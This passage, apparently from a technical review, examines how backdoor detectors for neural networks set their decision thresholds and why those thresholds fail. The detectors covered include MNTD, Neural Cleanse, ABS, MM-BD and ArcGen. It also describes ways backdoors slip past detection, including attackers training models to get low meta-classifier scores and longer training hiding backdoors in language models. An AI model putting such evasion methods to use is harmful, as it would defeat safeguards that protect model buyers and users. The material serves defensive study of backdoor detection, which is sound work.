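| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.03 | 8.09 | 52.34% | 7.89 | 52.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | −2.90 | 8.57 | 50.00% | 8.14 | 49.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | −3.26 | 7.64 | 50.00% | 7.24 | 50.00% |

The meta-classifiers scored nearly every test model above the threshold, and half of those models were backdoored. Their accuracy was therefore close to 50%, which Qiu and colleagues call akin to guessing, although the classifications were not random.

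The table and the AUC together show this. Every test median is above the threshold, so each meta-classifier flagged at least half of the test models. An accuracy of exactly 50% on a balanced set means that it flagged the same share, q, of the clean models as of the backdoored ones. The ROC curve therefore passes through the point (q, q). To the left of that point the curve is no higher than q, and to the right it is no higher than 1, so the area under it is at most

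q × q + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q(1 − q)

In the re-test, MNTD's AUC on CIFAR-10 with modification attacks was about 96%. An AUC that high requires q(1 − q) to be at most 0.04, and since q is at least one half, q must be at least 0.958. So if a meta-classifier had an AUC of 96% and an accuracy of 50%, it flagged at least 95.8% of the clean models. The best accuracy in the table, 52.54%, is 269 correct verdicts out of 512, 13 more than a defender would get by flagging every model.

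A threshold at the test median would have given far higher accuracy with the same scores. If the clean and backdoored scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 96% would correspond to an accuracy of about 89%. The 39-percentage-point gap between that and 50% would come entirely from where the threshold was set.

The five meta-classifiers for a task also produce scores in different ranges. For digit classifiers under modification attacks, the test median ranges from 1.60 to 15.70 across the five. The distance between the shadow median and the test median ranges from 6.0 to 20.4 on digits and from 3.4 to 11.5 on photographs, so a defender who measured this distance for one meta-classifier could not use it to correct another. A majority vote would not help either, because all five scored the test models too high. Qiu and colleagues attribute the high scores to training, since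 better-trained networks tend to score higher whether or not they have a backdoor.

This spread also affects a hardened version of MNTD. Xu and colleagues found that an attacker who knows the meta-classifier can train a backdoored model to get a low score from it. In the hardened version, the defender gives the meta-classifier new random weights, keeps them secret and tunes only the queries. The average AUC against such attackers was about 90%. But each new set of weights produces its own range of scores, so the defender would need a new threshold every time.

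The re-test seems faithful, because Qiu and colleagues' shadow and test models had almost the same accuracies as the originals, about 39% and 61% on CIFAR-10. But the ten rows are not independent experiments, because the meta-classifiers for each task differ mainly in their starting weights. The evidence covers two image tasks, both with shadow models trained on 2% of the data.

### Other thresholds a defender could try

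A threshold of zero does not work reliably. The third CIFAR-10 meta-classifier had a shadow median of 0.03, so its accuracy of about 52% is almost exactly what a threshold of zero would give. Two others had shadow medians of −0.24 and −0.36 and were right on 50% of the models, and zero would probably have done no better. The table doesn't show whether zero would work for the rest. The fifth MNIST meta-classifier, for example, scored nearly all the test models above −4.39 and half of them above 1.60. Many clean models may have scored below zero, which would have made zero a reasonable threshold, but a defender with only one model to inspect couldn't tell whether they had.

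A defender could also use the clean shadow models alone and flag anything that scores above, say, 99% of them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses the strictest form of this rule, setting the threshold at the highest score among held-out clean models. With MNTD, a threshold set this way would probably do as badly as the shadow median. If the meta-classifier separates the shadow models well, nearly all the clean ones score below the median, so even a high percentile of their scores is near or below it. Berta and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on models known to be clean or trojaned. On well-separated shadow models, that rule would also put the threshold between the two groups, near the median.

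All these rules assume that clean shadow models and clean inspected models get similar scores. When that assumption fails, changing how models are scored can help more than changing the rule. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size before scoring removed the two false alarms caused by a lower learning rate, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. MNTD's defender can't apply this correction because it requires access to the weights.

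The remaining option is to set the threshold on models that resemble the inspected one, and nothing in the re-test rules it out. The test median is itself a threshold of this kind, although Qiu and colleagues needed 512 models to compute it. Far fewer might do. Suppose again that the scores are normal and the AUC is 96%. With ten clean and ten backdoored models, the midpoint between the two average scores would typically miss the best threshold by 0.22 standard deviations, which lowers the accuracy by only about half a percentage point. (A very low false positive rate would still take thousands of clean models to establish.)

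Making the models similar enough is harder. Xu and colleagues set aside 256 clean and 256 backdoored models for validation, but they trained these on the same 2% of the data as the shadow models, so a threshold set on them would probably be too low as well. The defender would need about as much data as the attacker, and similar training settings. Qiu and colleagues report that fully training one ResNet50, a much larger network than the shadow models, takes about one hour, so training twenty would take about 20 hours. That might be worthwhile for a marketplace that inspects many models for the same task, but a buyer with enough data and computing power could train the network they wanted instead.

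### Further tests and later meta-classifiers

*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, describes a backdoor that stays dormant until someone converts the network to 8-bit numbers to run it on a small device. The paper notes that Xu and colleagues had not specified how to judge a single model, so the researchers used the shadow median as the threshold and had the five meta-classifiers vote. Accuracy was 50% on 20 clean and 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. The thresholds ranged from −4.29 to 0.13, and the test medians, before conversion, ranged from 2.51 to 13.27.

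These figures resemble those in the table, but the AUC was only 49.6% before conversion and 46.5% after it, when the backdoor was active. The ranking had failed too, so a better threshold would not have helped. The 50% accuracy alone does not distinguish this failure from the one on CIFAR-10 in the re-test, where the AUC was 96%.

*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, which presents an attack with several triggers, also took its threshold from the training models. All of its backdoored models scored below the threshold, and the paper concludes that the attack resists MNTD. Scores can shift a lot between sets of models, so this conclusion needs a comparison with clean models trained in the same way. If the clean models scored even lower, MNTD would have ranked the models correctly and only the threshold would have been wrong.

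Some later meta-classifiers produce a verdict directly. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains about 20 shadow models instead of thousands. The method adds a border of adjustable pixels to images from an unrelated task and tunes the border until the network can classify the images. This works less well if the network has a backdoor. A random forest of 10,000 decision trees then labels the network "clean" or "backdoor" based on its responses. Such a forest normally decides by majority, so its threshold is half of the trees.

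Huang and colleagues report an F1 score as well as the AUC. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of flagged models that are backdoored, so unlike AUC it falls when the threshold is badly placed. But even a detector that flags every model has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set. A reduced version of their method with a single shadow model scored 0.81 on one CIFAR-10 test.

*Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco et al.) reports accuracy, which also depends on the threshold. Its meta-classifier reads a network's weights directly and was trained on about 4,000 clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. Its accuracy exceeded 99% when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers, but the paper reports only "some success" with other triggers. A threshold learned in training can evidently work very well when the inspected models are like the training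 models.

*ArcGen* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the defender's goal as a yes-or-no decision about one model but measures detection by AUC. Its method resembles MNTD, with extra layers that make the responses of networks with different architectures look alike. It also gives the defender 45% of the training data, so clean shadow models and clean inspected models are almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10, at 89.4% and 89.6%. Both changes should make it easier to apply a threshold chosen on the shadow models to an inspected model.

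The AUCs suggest that a single threshold would still fit some architectures badly. On CIFAR-10 with patch triggers, ArcGen's AUC averages 0.88 when Yang and colleagues test each of six architectures separately, but 0.80 when they pool all the models. Pooling lowers the AUC when some architectures score higher than others regardless of backdoors. When Yang and colleagues ran MNTD on the same models, its AUC was about 0.7 even on the three architectures it had trained on. Xu and colleagues had reported 0.92 for CIFAR-10, so how well MNTD ranks models also depends on the set-up.

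*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) reports true and false positive rates and explains how the researchers chose the threshold for their detector, DFBScanner. They trained a separate set of 160 clean and 864 backdoored models for this purpose. They also used this set to configure the detectors they compared with DFBScanner, because three of those had fixed thresholds that were no longer optimal when the dataset or architecture changed. They chose values for another DFBScanner setting in three ways: one for all the models, one for each dataset, and one for each combination of dataset and architecture.

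## Why scores shift between shadow models and inspected models

The thresholds that Qiu and colleagues took from MNTD's shadow models were too low because the inspected models, including the clean ones, scored higher. The two groups are trained on different amounts of data, and in practice they may also differ in training time and architecture. Several researchers have varied these factors to see how they affect a detector.

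### A thousand images against twenty-five thousand

In the CIFAR-10 tests by Xu and colleagues, the attacker trained the test models on 25,000 of the 50,000 training images, and the defender trained the shadow models on 1,000. According to Qiu and colleagues, the released code trains a shadow model for 100 epochs (passes through its images) and a test model for four. Both update their weights after every batch of 100 images, so a shadow model gets 100 × 10 = 1,000 updates and a test model gets 4 × 250 = 1,000. The test model learns from 25 times as many different images in the same number of updates.

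This is enough to produce the accuracy gap of 22 percentage points described earlier. In Xu and colleagues' figures, the gap is 17 points on spoken commands, three on handwritten digits and two on film reviews. A defender can't use the accuracy gap to predict how far the scores will move, because the threshold from the shadow models did as badly on digits, where the gap is small, as it did on photographs.

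The backdoors in the shadow models were also weaker than those in the test models. In Qiu and colleagues' reproduction, the attack success rate of the backdoored shadow models averaged about 86% on digits and 82% on photographs, while it was 99.7% on both for test models with patch triggers. With an average of 82%, the trigger may seldom work in some shadow models, especially since the defender may poison as few as 5% of the images (50 out of 1,000). Such a model behaves much like a clean one, but the meta-classifier trains on it as a backdoored example.

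### Changing how the test models are trained

Qiu and colleagues suspected that the training settings caused the shift, and tested this on CIFAR-10. They kept the shadow models and the meta-classifier unchanged and trained new test models with the same architecture as before, 256 clean and 256 backdoored for each setting. They varied the number of epochs, the batch size and the share of the training data used, one at a time, and made each change to only the clean models or only the backdoored ones.

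All three settings change the number of updates. The table gives the most extreme values described for the first two, and the number of updates each value produces.

| Setting varied | Clean models | Updates | Backdoored models | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 epochs, batches of 100 | 1,000 | 4 epochs, batches of 100 | 1,000 |
| Epochs | 8 epochs | 2,000 | 1 epoch | 250 |
| Batch size | batches of 32 | about 3,100 | batches of 400 | about 250 |

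The AUC fell when the clean models trained for more epochs or on more images, and when the backdoored models trained for fewer epochs or on fewer images. The largest reported drop came from changing the number of epochs. With patch triggers, the AUC fell from 96% to 50% when the clean models trained for eight epochs instead of four. With blended triggers, it fell to about 65% when the backdoored models trained for one epoch instead of four.

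An AUC of 50% does not mean that the meta-classifier had stopped responding to backdoors. Suppose that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that a backdoor adds b to a model's score, and that four more epochs add a. If only the clean models get the extra epochs, then

AUC = Φ((b − a) / (σ√2))

With no extra epochs, a = 0, so an AUC of 96% gives b ≈ 2.5σ. After four extra epochs, an AUC of 50% gives a = b. Under these assumptions, the extra epochs raise a clean model's score as much as a backdoor does.

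The same assumptions show what would happen to a threshold halfway between the two classes when all the models have trained for four epochs. The last row is based on the assumption that the extra epochs add as much to the scores of backdoored models as to those of clean models.

| Clean models | Backdoored models | AUC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 epochs | 4 epochs | 96% | 89% | 11% |
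| 8 epochs | 4 epochs | 50% | 89% | 89% |
| 8 epochs | 8 epochs | 96% | about 100% | 89% |

A clean model that trained for eight epochs has an 89% chance of being flagged, whether or not the AUC shows a problem. The buyer of a single model often cannot find out how long it trained.

### Forty fully trained networks

Even eight epochs is short for a model that somebody intends to sell, so Qiu and colleagues trained 40 VGG11 networks, half of them backdoored, on all of CIFAR-10 until training had largely converged. Each network trained for 50 epochs, or 25,000 updates. The researchers then compared the same backdoored networks with clean ones that had trained for 100 epochs.

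| Networks | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Median score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 | 80.02% | 46.83 | 43.2% |
| Backdoored | 50 | 79.84% | 45.18 | |
| Clean | 100 | 80.65% | 82.86 | 13.3% |
| Backdoored | 50 | 79.84% | 45.18 | |

These scores are far outside the earlier range. The shadow medians for CIFAR-10 lay between −3.26 and 0.03, so a defender who used one as the threshold would almost certainly have flagged all 40 networks.

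In the first comparison, the ranking failed as well, although both classes had trained in the same way. With 20 networks of each kind, a detector scoring at random would get an AUC between about 32% and 68% in 95% of cases. The AUC of 43.2% is therefore compatible with chance, but not with the 96% that MNTD reached on the small networks. The second result, 13.3%, is much too low to be chance. In about 87% of pairs, the clean network, which had trained for longer, scored above the backdoored one.

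The extra 50 epochs improved the clean networks' accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points but raised their median score from 47 to 83. One possible cause is that the meta-classifier takes logits as input, as Qiu and colleagues found in the released code. Logits are the raw class scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Further training often makes them larger even when the predicted classes stay the same, because more confident correct predictions lower the training loss. Larger inputs would tend to push the meta-classifier's output further from zero. If so, rescaling each model's logits to a typical size before scoring might remove part of the shift, and a defender could do that without seeing the weights.

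### Does the score measure the backdoor or the training?

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the meta-classifier gives high scores to well-trained models in general. They suggest that backdoored models scored higher in the original tests because a trigger is easy to learn. After 1,000 updates, a backdoored network still misclassifies many ordinary photographs but responds to the trigger almost every time, and its score is higher because that part of its training is complete. A clean network gets a similar score once it is fully trained.

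This would explain why every change in the controlled experiments had an effect in the same direction, and why the ranking disappeared in the VGG11 networks. But the controlled experiments can't establish it alone, because the researchers changed one class at a time. Any score that depends partly on training will rank models badly if the clean ones have trained for longer. The researchers would have had to give both classes the extra epochs to find out whether the ranking holds after longer training.

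The first VGG11 comparison treated both classes alike, but its networks had a different architecture from the shadow models and were trained on twice as much data as the earlier test models, with 25 times as many updates. Any of these differences could have ruined the ranking. The evidence is also limited to convolutional networks on one dataset, and the VGG11 comparison used only 20 networks of each kind.

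"Well trained" is also hard to define. The original shadow and test models received the same number of updates but had very different scores. The scores of the two sets of clean VGG11 networks also differed widely, though their accuracy was almost the same. A defender correcting for training would therefore need to know more than the number of updates or the accuracy.

Later results for MNTD suggest that full training does not by itself hide a backdoor. Yang and colleagues retrained MNTD with well-trained shadow models and tested it on similarly well-trained classifiers of German traffic signs. The clean networks averaged about 95% accuracy. With patch triggers, the AUC was between 0.87 and 0.97 for the three architectures that the shadow models covered. On CIFAR-10, as mentioned earlier, the AUC was only about 0.7. MNTD can evidently rank fully trained models, at least on some tasks, when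 the shadow models are fully trained too. This suggests that the mismatch in training was an important part of the VGG11 failure, and it means that the defender can't save effort by training shadow models poorly.

### Rankings that transfer

Xu and colleagues had tested mismatches themselves, with much better results. In one experiment, the defender did not know the architecture of the inspected model. The models classified photographs as dogs or cats. The attacker had 50% of the training data and the defender had 10%. The researchers left out each of six architectures in turn. The defender trained 32 clean and 32 backdoored shadow models of each of the other five, then inspected 16 clean and 16 backdoored models of the one left out.

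| Architecture left out | AUC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.98% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.84% |
| DenseNet-169 | 82.03% |
| MobileNet | 87.89% |
| GoogLeNet | 85.94% |

With only 32 inspected models per architecture, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, so the differences between the rows mean little. All six figures are still well above chance. MobileNet and GoogLeNet did no worse than the other four architectures, even though only those four had a close relative among the shadow models (ResNet-18, for example, had ResNet-50).

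In another experiment, the defender had data from a different source. For handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues trained the shadow models on USPS, an older collection of digit images, instead of MNIST. These models reached only 81.6% accuracy on MNIST, but the AUC was still 98.8% for patch triggers and 99.6% for blended ones. For photographs, they trained the shadow models on ten TinyImageNet classes that roughly match those of CIFAR-10. These models had 34% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the AUC was 83.4% for patch triggers and 93.8% for blended ones. When the shadow models were trained on CIFAR-10 itself, the AUC was 92.0% and 95.5%, respectively.

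These results are consistent with Qiu and colleagues'. Within each of these tests, the clean and backdoored inspected models came from the same attacker's data and training settings. If the mismatch raises all their scores together, their ranking stays the same. An AUC of 98.8% with USPS shadow models is therefore compatible with a shift of any size, and Xu and colleagues do not report error rates at a threshold, which would reveal a shift. The threshold had already failed when the shadow models shared the inspected models' architecture and dataset, so it is unlikely to work when they do not.

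*TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2024) gives similar evidence from a different kind of detector. For each class, the method starts from a random image and adjusts it to make the inspected network's output for that class as low as possible, then repeats the process to make the output as high as possible. The finished images often contain traces of the trigger, because adding the trigger is an easy way to lower the output for any class other than the attacker's. A classifier trained on shadow models then uses the images, or a summary of their pixel values, to predict whether the network is trojaned. Hussein and colleagues designed the method mainly for defenders who have the network's weights, but report that it also works without them.

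In their mismatch test, the attacker trained on 50% of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and the defender trained on 4% to 10%, with no images in common. The shadow models were 500 clean and 500 backdoored small ResNet10 networks. Hussein and colleagues poisoned 5% of the defender's images, compared with 2% of the attacker's, because a smaller share did not reliably produce backdoors with so little data. Using 6% of the data was enough for an excellent AUC when the inspected models were also ResNet10 networks, but the AUC fell to between about 0.8 and 0.9 when they were VGG16 networks.

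For tests without these mismatches, Hussein and colleagues report accuracy as well as AUC. On large vision transformers, their best variant had an AUC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 87%. If scores are normal with equal spread, an AUC of 0.94 allows an accuracy of at most about 86%, so the classifier's threshold must have been close to the best one. On CIFAR-10 networks, the AUC was 0.99 and the accuracy 96%, again about as high as the AUC allows. A threshold learned from other models can work well when those models resemble the inspected ones. For the mismatched networks they report only AUC, so we don't know how accurate the classifier would be after a change from ResNet10 to VGG16.

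### Rankings that do not transfer

More recent work also casts doubt on whether rankings transfer. Yang and colleagues trained MNTD on three architectures and tested it on three others, using 256 clean and 256 backdoored shadow models for each training architecture. The table shows the AUC of MNTD and of their own method, ArcGen, for patch triggers on traffic signs.

| Architecture | Among the shadow models? | MNTD | ArcGen |
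|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | yes | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SENet18 | yes | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | yes | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | no | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | no | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNetB0 | no | 0.52 | 0.62 |

Yang and colleagues found that MNTD did little better than chance on unfamiliar architectures, whereas Xu and colleagues had found AUCs above 0.80. Part of the difference may come from the number of training architectures, since Yang and colleagues used three and Xu and colleagues used five. The choice of architectures matters too. When Yang and colleagues added MobileNetV2 to the shadow models, MNTD's AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 on MobileNetV2 but only to 0.56 on EfficientNetB0.

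Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the outputs that the meta-classifier uses as features. When they plotted these features, networks with different architectures formed separate clusters, even though they did the same task and received the same queries. A meta-classifier trained to separate clean from backdoored networks in one cluster therefore has little basis for separating them in another. ArcGen is designed to bring the clusters together. During training, a second network predicts the architecture from the features, and ArcGen adjusts the features until those predictions fail. It also makes the features more similar for shadow models that have the same backdoor but different architectures. Without these two steps, the AUC on the unfamiliar architectures dropped back to between 0.49 and 0.59.

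Scores probably still shift after this alignment, since ArcGen's AUC was lower on pooled CIFAR-10 models. Pooling also lowered AUC when the shadow models classified ten ImageNet categories and the inspected models classified ten different ones. For patch triggers, ArcGen's AUC averaged 0.82 over the eight architectures but was 0.76 for all the models together. MNTD's AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.63.

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reports verdicts instead of AUC. In one setting, its meta-classifier, which uses statistics of a language model's weights, caught all the backdoored models, but it caught none when those models had been trained more intensively than the reference models. More training had the opposite effect with MNTD, making clean models look backdoored. A defender who knows that an inspected model was trained for longer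 than the shadow models still has to find out which way this moves the detector's scores.

Thresholds can be unstable even when the training settings match. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) examines attacks that identify a network's training data, and sets their thresholds using only shadow models. Each of 256 shadow models takes a turn as the target, and its threshold is the median of the thresholds that give the desired false positive rate on the other 255. Although the models all share the same training set-up, the thresholds were unstable at very low false positive rates and became more reproducible only at higher rates.

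## Neural Cleanse, ABS and MM-BD: thresholds that need no other models

A threshold taken from shadow models works only if those models score like the inspected model. Some detectors avoid this problem by comparing the inspected network's classes with one another. A backdoor usually steers inputs into one class, the attacker's target, so in a ten-class network the other nine provide a baseline for that network. Longer training or a different architecture affects all ten classes, and if it affects them equally, the comparison cancels out the effect. The same threshold might then work for every network.

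### A trigger for every class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the best-known detector of this kind, starts from the idea that a trigger is a shortcut. A small sticker is enough to make a backdoored network call every image a stop sign, while with a clean network you would have to change a large part of each image. The detector therefore takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that moves images from all the other classes into it.

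Like the triggers in MNTD's shadow models, a pattern consists of a mask m and colours Δ, but here the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so the pattern may replace a pixel only partly. For a class y, the detector applies the pattern to each clean image x to get an altered image x′, and adjusts m and Δ to minimise

loss(y, f(x′)) + λ × |m|

The loss is small when the network f assigns the altered image to y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ controls how strongly the search favours small patterns. The detector adjusts λ during the search so that the final pattern makes f assign more than 99% of the images to y. The final value of |m| is the trigger size for y.

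For the attacker's class, the search often finds something close to the real trigger. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the real trigger covered 16 pixels and the reconstructed one had a size of 12. The reconstruction can also be much smaller than the real trigger, as in one face-recognition network where the sizes were 171 and 576. This difference doesn't matter for detection, which only requires the attacker's class to have an unusually small trigger.

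### The anomaly index

Once every class has a trigger size, Neural Cleanse measures how far the smallest one lies below the median:

index = |min − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. In a normal distribution it equals 0.6745 standard deviations, so multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. An index of 2 therefore means that the smallest trigger is about two standard deviations below the median. MAD is useful because one extreme value, such as the size for a backdoored class, hardly affects it. Wang, Yao and colleagues declare a network backdoored if the index is above 2.

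Suppose the trigger sizes in a ten-class network are 12, 58, 63, 66, 70, 74, 77, 81, 88 and 95 pixels. The median is 72. The sorted distances from it are 2, 2, 5, 6, 9, 9, 14, 16, 23 and 60, so the MAD is 9 and the estimated standard deviation is 1.4826 × 9 ≈ 13.3. The index is 60/13.3 ≈ 4.5, and the detector flags the network.

If the smallest size were 52 instead of 12, the median and the MAD would stay the same and the index would be 1.5, so the network would pass. If it were 45, the index would be 2.02 and the detector would flag the network, even if the class were merely easy to imitate.

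Doubling all ten sizes or adding 50 pixels to each leaves the index unchanged, whereas a shift of this kind made MNTD's thresholds useless. The index does change if training or architecture changes how spread out the sizes are relative to the gap below the median.

### Two classes, three classes

With only two classes, the comparison tells the defender nothing. Qiu and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Let the trigger sizes be a and b, with a < b. The median is (a + b)/2, and both sizes lie (b − a)/2 away from it, so the MAD is also (b − a)/2. The index is then

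((b − a)/2) / (1.4826 × (b − a)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

This is true however small a is. Neural Cleanse therefore passes every two-class network, including one that a single altered pixel can control.

The detector works only a little better with three classes. If the sizes are a < b < c, the median is b and the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps, b − a and c − b. The index exceeds 2 only when b − a is at least 2.97 times c − b. With sizes of 12, 60 and 70, the gaps are 48 and 10, so the detector flags the network. If the largest size is 80, the second gap grows to 20 and the network passes, although the suspicious class still has a trigger size of 12.

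### More classes, more false alarms

Wang, Yao and colleagues write that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of the centre, but that figure applies to a single value chosen in advance. Neural Cleanse tests the smallest of K values, so each additional class gives a clean network another chance to cross the cut-off.

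Suppose that the trigger sizes of a clean network are independent and normally distributed, with a known centre and spread. Any one class then has a 2.28% chance of lying more than two standard deviations below the centre. The chance that at least one of K classes does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0228)^K

The false positive rate is 21% for ten classes and 63% for the 43 classes of GTSRB, a standard dataset of German traffic signs. Keeping it at 5% would require a cut-off of about 2.57 for ten classes and 3.04 for 43.

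Real trigger sizes don't follow this statistical model exactly. They can't be negative, similar classes may have similar sizes, and the detector has to estimate the centre and spread from the same few values. One network in Neural Cleanse recognises 1,283 people, each as a separate class. Under the statistical model, about 29 of these classes would cross the cut-off even without a backdoor. In the backdoored version, 23 clean classes crossed it along with the attacker's, while no class crossed it in the clean version.

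In the original tests, all six backdoored networks had an index above 3 and the matching clean networks were all below 2, so there were no false alarms. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, ran Neural Cleanse on 25 clean networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the default weight λ, the detector flagged four of them, or 16%, close to the simple model's 21%. Three other settings of the search gave false positive rates of 4%, 24% and 28%. The false positive rate at a threshold of 2 therefore depends on how the defender reconstructs the triggers as well as on the number of classes.

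### Deep networks on the wrong side of 2

Qiu and colleagues tested the cut-off on four large architectures. For each, they trained a clean and a backdoored network on CIFAR-10 and another pair on GTSRB. The backdoored networks all had a small, simple trigger that Neural Cleanse should find easily.

| Architecture | Layers | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | GTSRB (43 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | clean below 2, backdoored above | both above 2 |
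| ResNet101 | 101 | both below 2 | both above 2 |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | both below 2 | both below 2 |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | both below 2 | both below 2 |

Both verdicts were correct only for the first pair. In two of the other seven pairs, both networks were flagged as backdoored, and in the remaining five, both were judged clean. The two false alarms were on the task with 43 classes. This fits the simple model, but four clean networks per task are too few to confirm it.

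Moving the cut-off would not have solved the whole problem, because Qiu and colleagues found that the gap between the clean and backdoored indices shrank as the networks became deeper. The reconstructed triggers also looked less like the real trigger and more like ordinary features of the target class. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks compute more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. Comparing classes removes differences that all classes share, but it doesn't help if the attacker's class no longer stands out.

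### ABS and a success rate of 88%

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) also reconstructs triggers, but it scores them by how well they work instead of how small they are. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) assume that a backdoor depends on one neuron or a small group of neurons. The detector runs the network on clean images, changes the activation of one neuron while holding the others in its layer fixed, and records the effect on the output. A neuron is a suspect if some range of its activations strongly favours one class whatever the image shows. For each of about ten suspects, the detector reconstructs a trigger that activates the neuron and measures the share of clean images the trigger moves into the suspected class.

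According to Qiu and colleagues, the released code for *ABS* declares a network backdoored if the best reconstructed trigger succeeds on more than 88% of images. Unlike an anomaly index, this success rate can be interpreted on its own and does not require many classes for comparison. Liu and colleagues report detection rates above 90% in most of their tests, using one image per class. A modified version of *ABS* took part in the first four rounds of the TrojAI competition, according to the code published with the paper.

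Success rates differ greatly among clean networks, so a given rate doesn't mean the same thing for every network. Qiu and colleagues give the highest success rate for one clean network of each kind.

| Task | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| GTSRB | 0.09 | 0.33 |

All four clean scores are well below 0.88, so none would cause a false alarm. However, a score of 0.5 would be ordinary for a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10 but more than five times the clean value for a ResNet18 network trained on traffic signs. ABS would pass both networks, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch the second but also flag the clean VGG16 one. The defender would need a separate threshold for each architecture and dataset, found by testing clean networks of the same kind.

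ABS also missed several working backdoors in these tests. Some backdoored networks scored almost the same as clean networks of the same architecture, so no threshold would have separated them.

### From an index to a p-value

Neural Cleanse uses the same cut-off for any number of classes. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis instead calculate how extreme the largest of many values should be in a clean network. For each pair of a source class s and a target class t, their detector searches for a small change to the pixels that makes the network assign at least 80% of the images in s to t. A ten-class network has 10 × 9 = 90 such pairs. Each pair's statistic r is 1 divided by the size of the change, so suspicious pairs have large values.

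Judging the largest value requires a null distribution, which describes how r varies among pairs without a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, which is skewed and covers only positive numbers, to the inspected network's own pairs. A backdoor with one target class can involve at most K − 1 pairs, here nine, so they set aside the nine largest values and use the other 81. In a clean network, those nine belong to the null distribution too, and ignoring them would make its fitted tail too short. Xiang and colleagues therefore fit a gamma distribution cut off at the smallest of the nine to the 81 values.

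If G(r) is the share of this null distribution below r, and the values are independent, the chance that all K(K − 1) of them lie below the observed maximum is G(r_max) raised to that power. The p-value is the chance that at least one would be as large:

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1))

The detector flags a network as backdoored if p < 0.05. With ten classes, this requires an r_max so large that only about one value in 1,750 from the null distribution would exceed it. For clean networks, p should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the rule should flag 5% of them regardless of the number of classes.

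On CIFAR-10, five variants of the method detected 92% to 100% of the backdoored networks in each of three groups of 25, and flagged none of the 25 clean ones. Detection fell to between 44% and 52% when the researchers fitted the null distribution to all 90 values, because the backdoored pairs stretched it and no longer looked unusual.

Although zero false alarms among 25 clean networks is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 11%, another result suggests that the rate was below 5%. At a significance level of 0.2, the rule should have flagged 20% of the clean networks, but no variant flagged more than 8%. For one variant, the clean networks' p-values averaged 0.59 instead of 0.5. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the clean networks having fewer large values than expected under a gamma distribution.

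### MM-BD and the maximum margin

Two years later, the same three researchers and a colleague applied a similar test to a different statistic. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, use the maximum margin, which is the largest lead that any input can give a class over all the others:

r_c = max over x of [g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)]

where g_k(x) is the network's logit for class k. The detector starts from 30 random images, adjusts each one to increase the lead of class c, and keeps the best result. It needs neither clean images nor an assumption about what the trigger looks like.

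Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that the attacker's class should have an unusually large margin. The network overfits to the trigger because it is the same in every poisoned example, while the ordinary features of a class vary between images. This overfitting raises the logit of the attacker's class and lowers the others. In their example of a backdoored network, maximising the logit for "deer" pushed the other classes' logits well below their level in a clean network.

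The detector fits a gamma distribution H to all the margins except the largest and computes

p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

It again flags the network if p < 0.05. (The largest of K independent values calls for an exponent of K, but for ten classes the difference only raises the expected false positive rate from 5% to 5.5%.)

Suppose the null distribution is exponential, the simplest gamma distribution, and that nine of ten margins average 20 while the largest is 80. A single value from this distribution exceeds 80 with probability e^(−4) ≈ 1.8%, which would look significant by itself. Correcting for having picked the largest margin gives p = 1 − (1 − 0.018)^9 ≈ 0.15, so the network passes. The detector would flag it only if the largest margin were above about 103.

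In a clean network, the largest margin is an ordinary value, so excluding it makes the margins look more tightly grouped than they are. If clean margins were independent and exponentially distributed, and the detector averaged the remaining margins without correcting for the exclusion, it would flag 17% of clean ten-class networks. With 100 classes it would flag 7%, because one missing value matters less.

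### Measured error rates

Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared MM-BD with the earlier detectors on their own clean networks. The table shows the share of these networks that each detector wrongly flagged as trojaned.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean networks | Neural Cleanse | ABS | Xiang and colleagues | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 30 | 43% | 7% | 23% | 13% |
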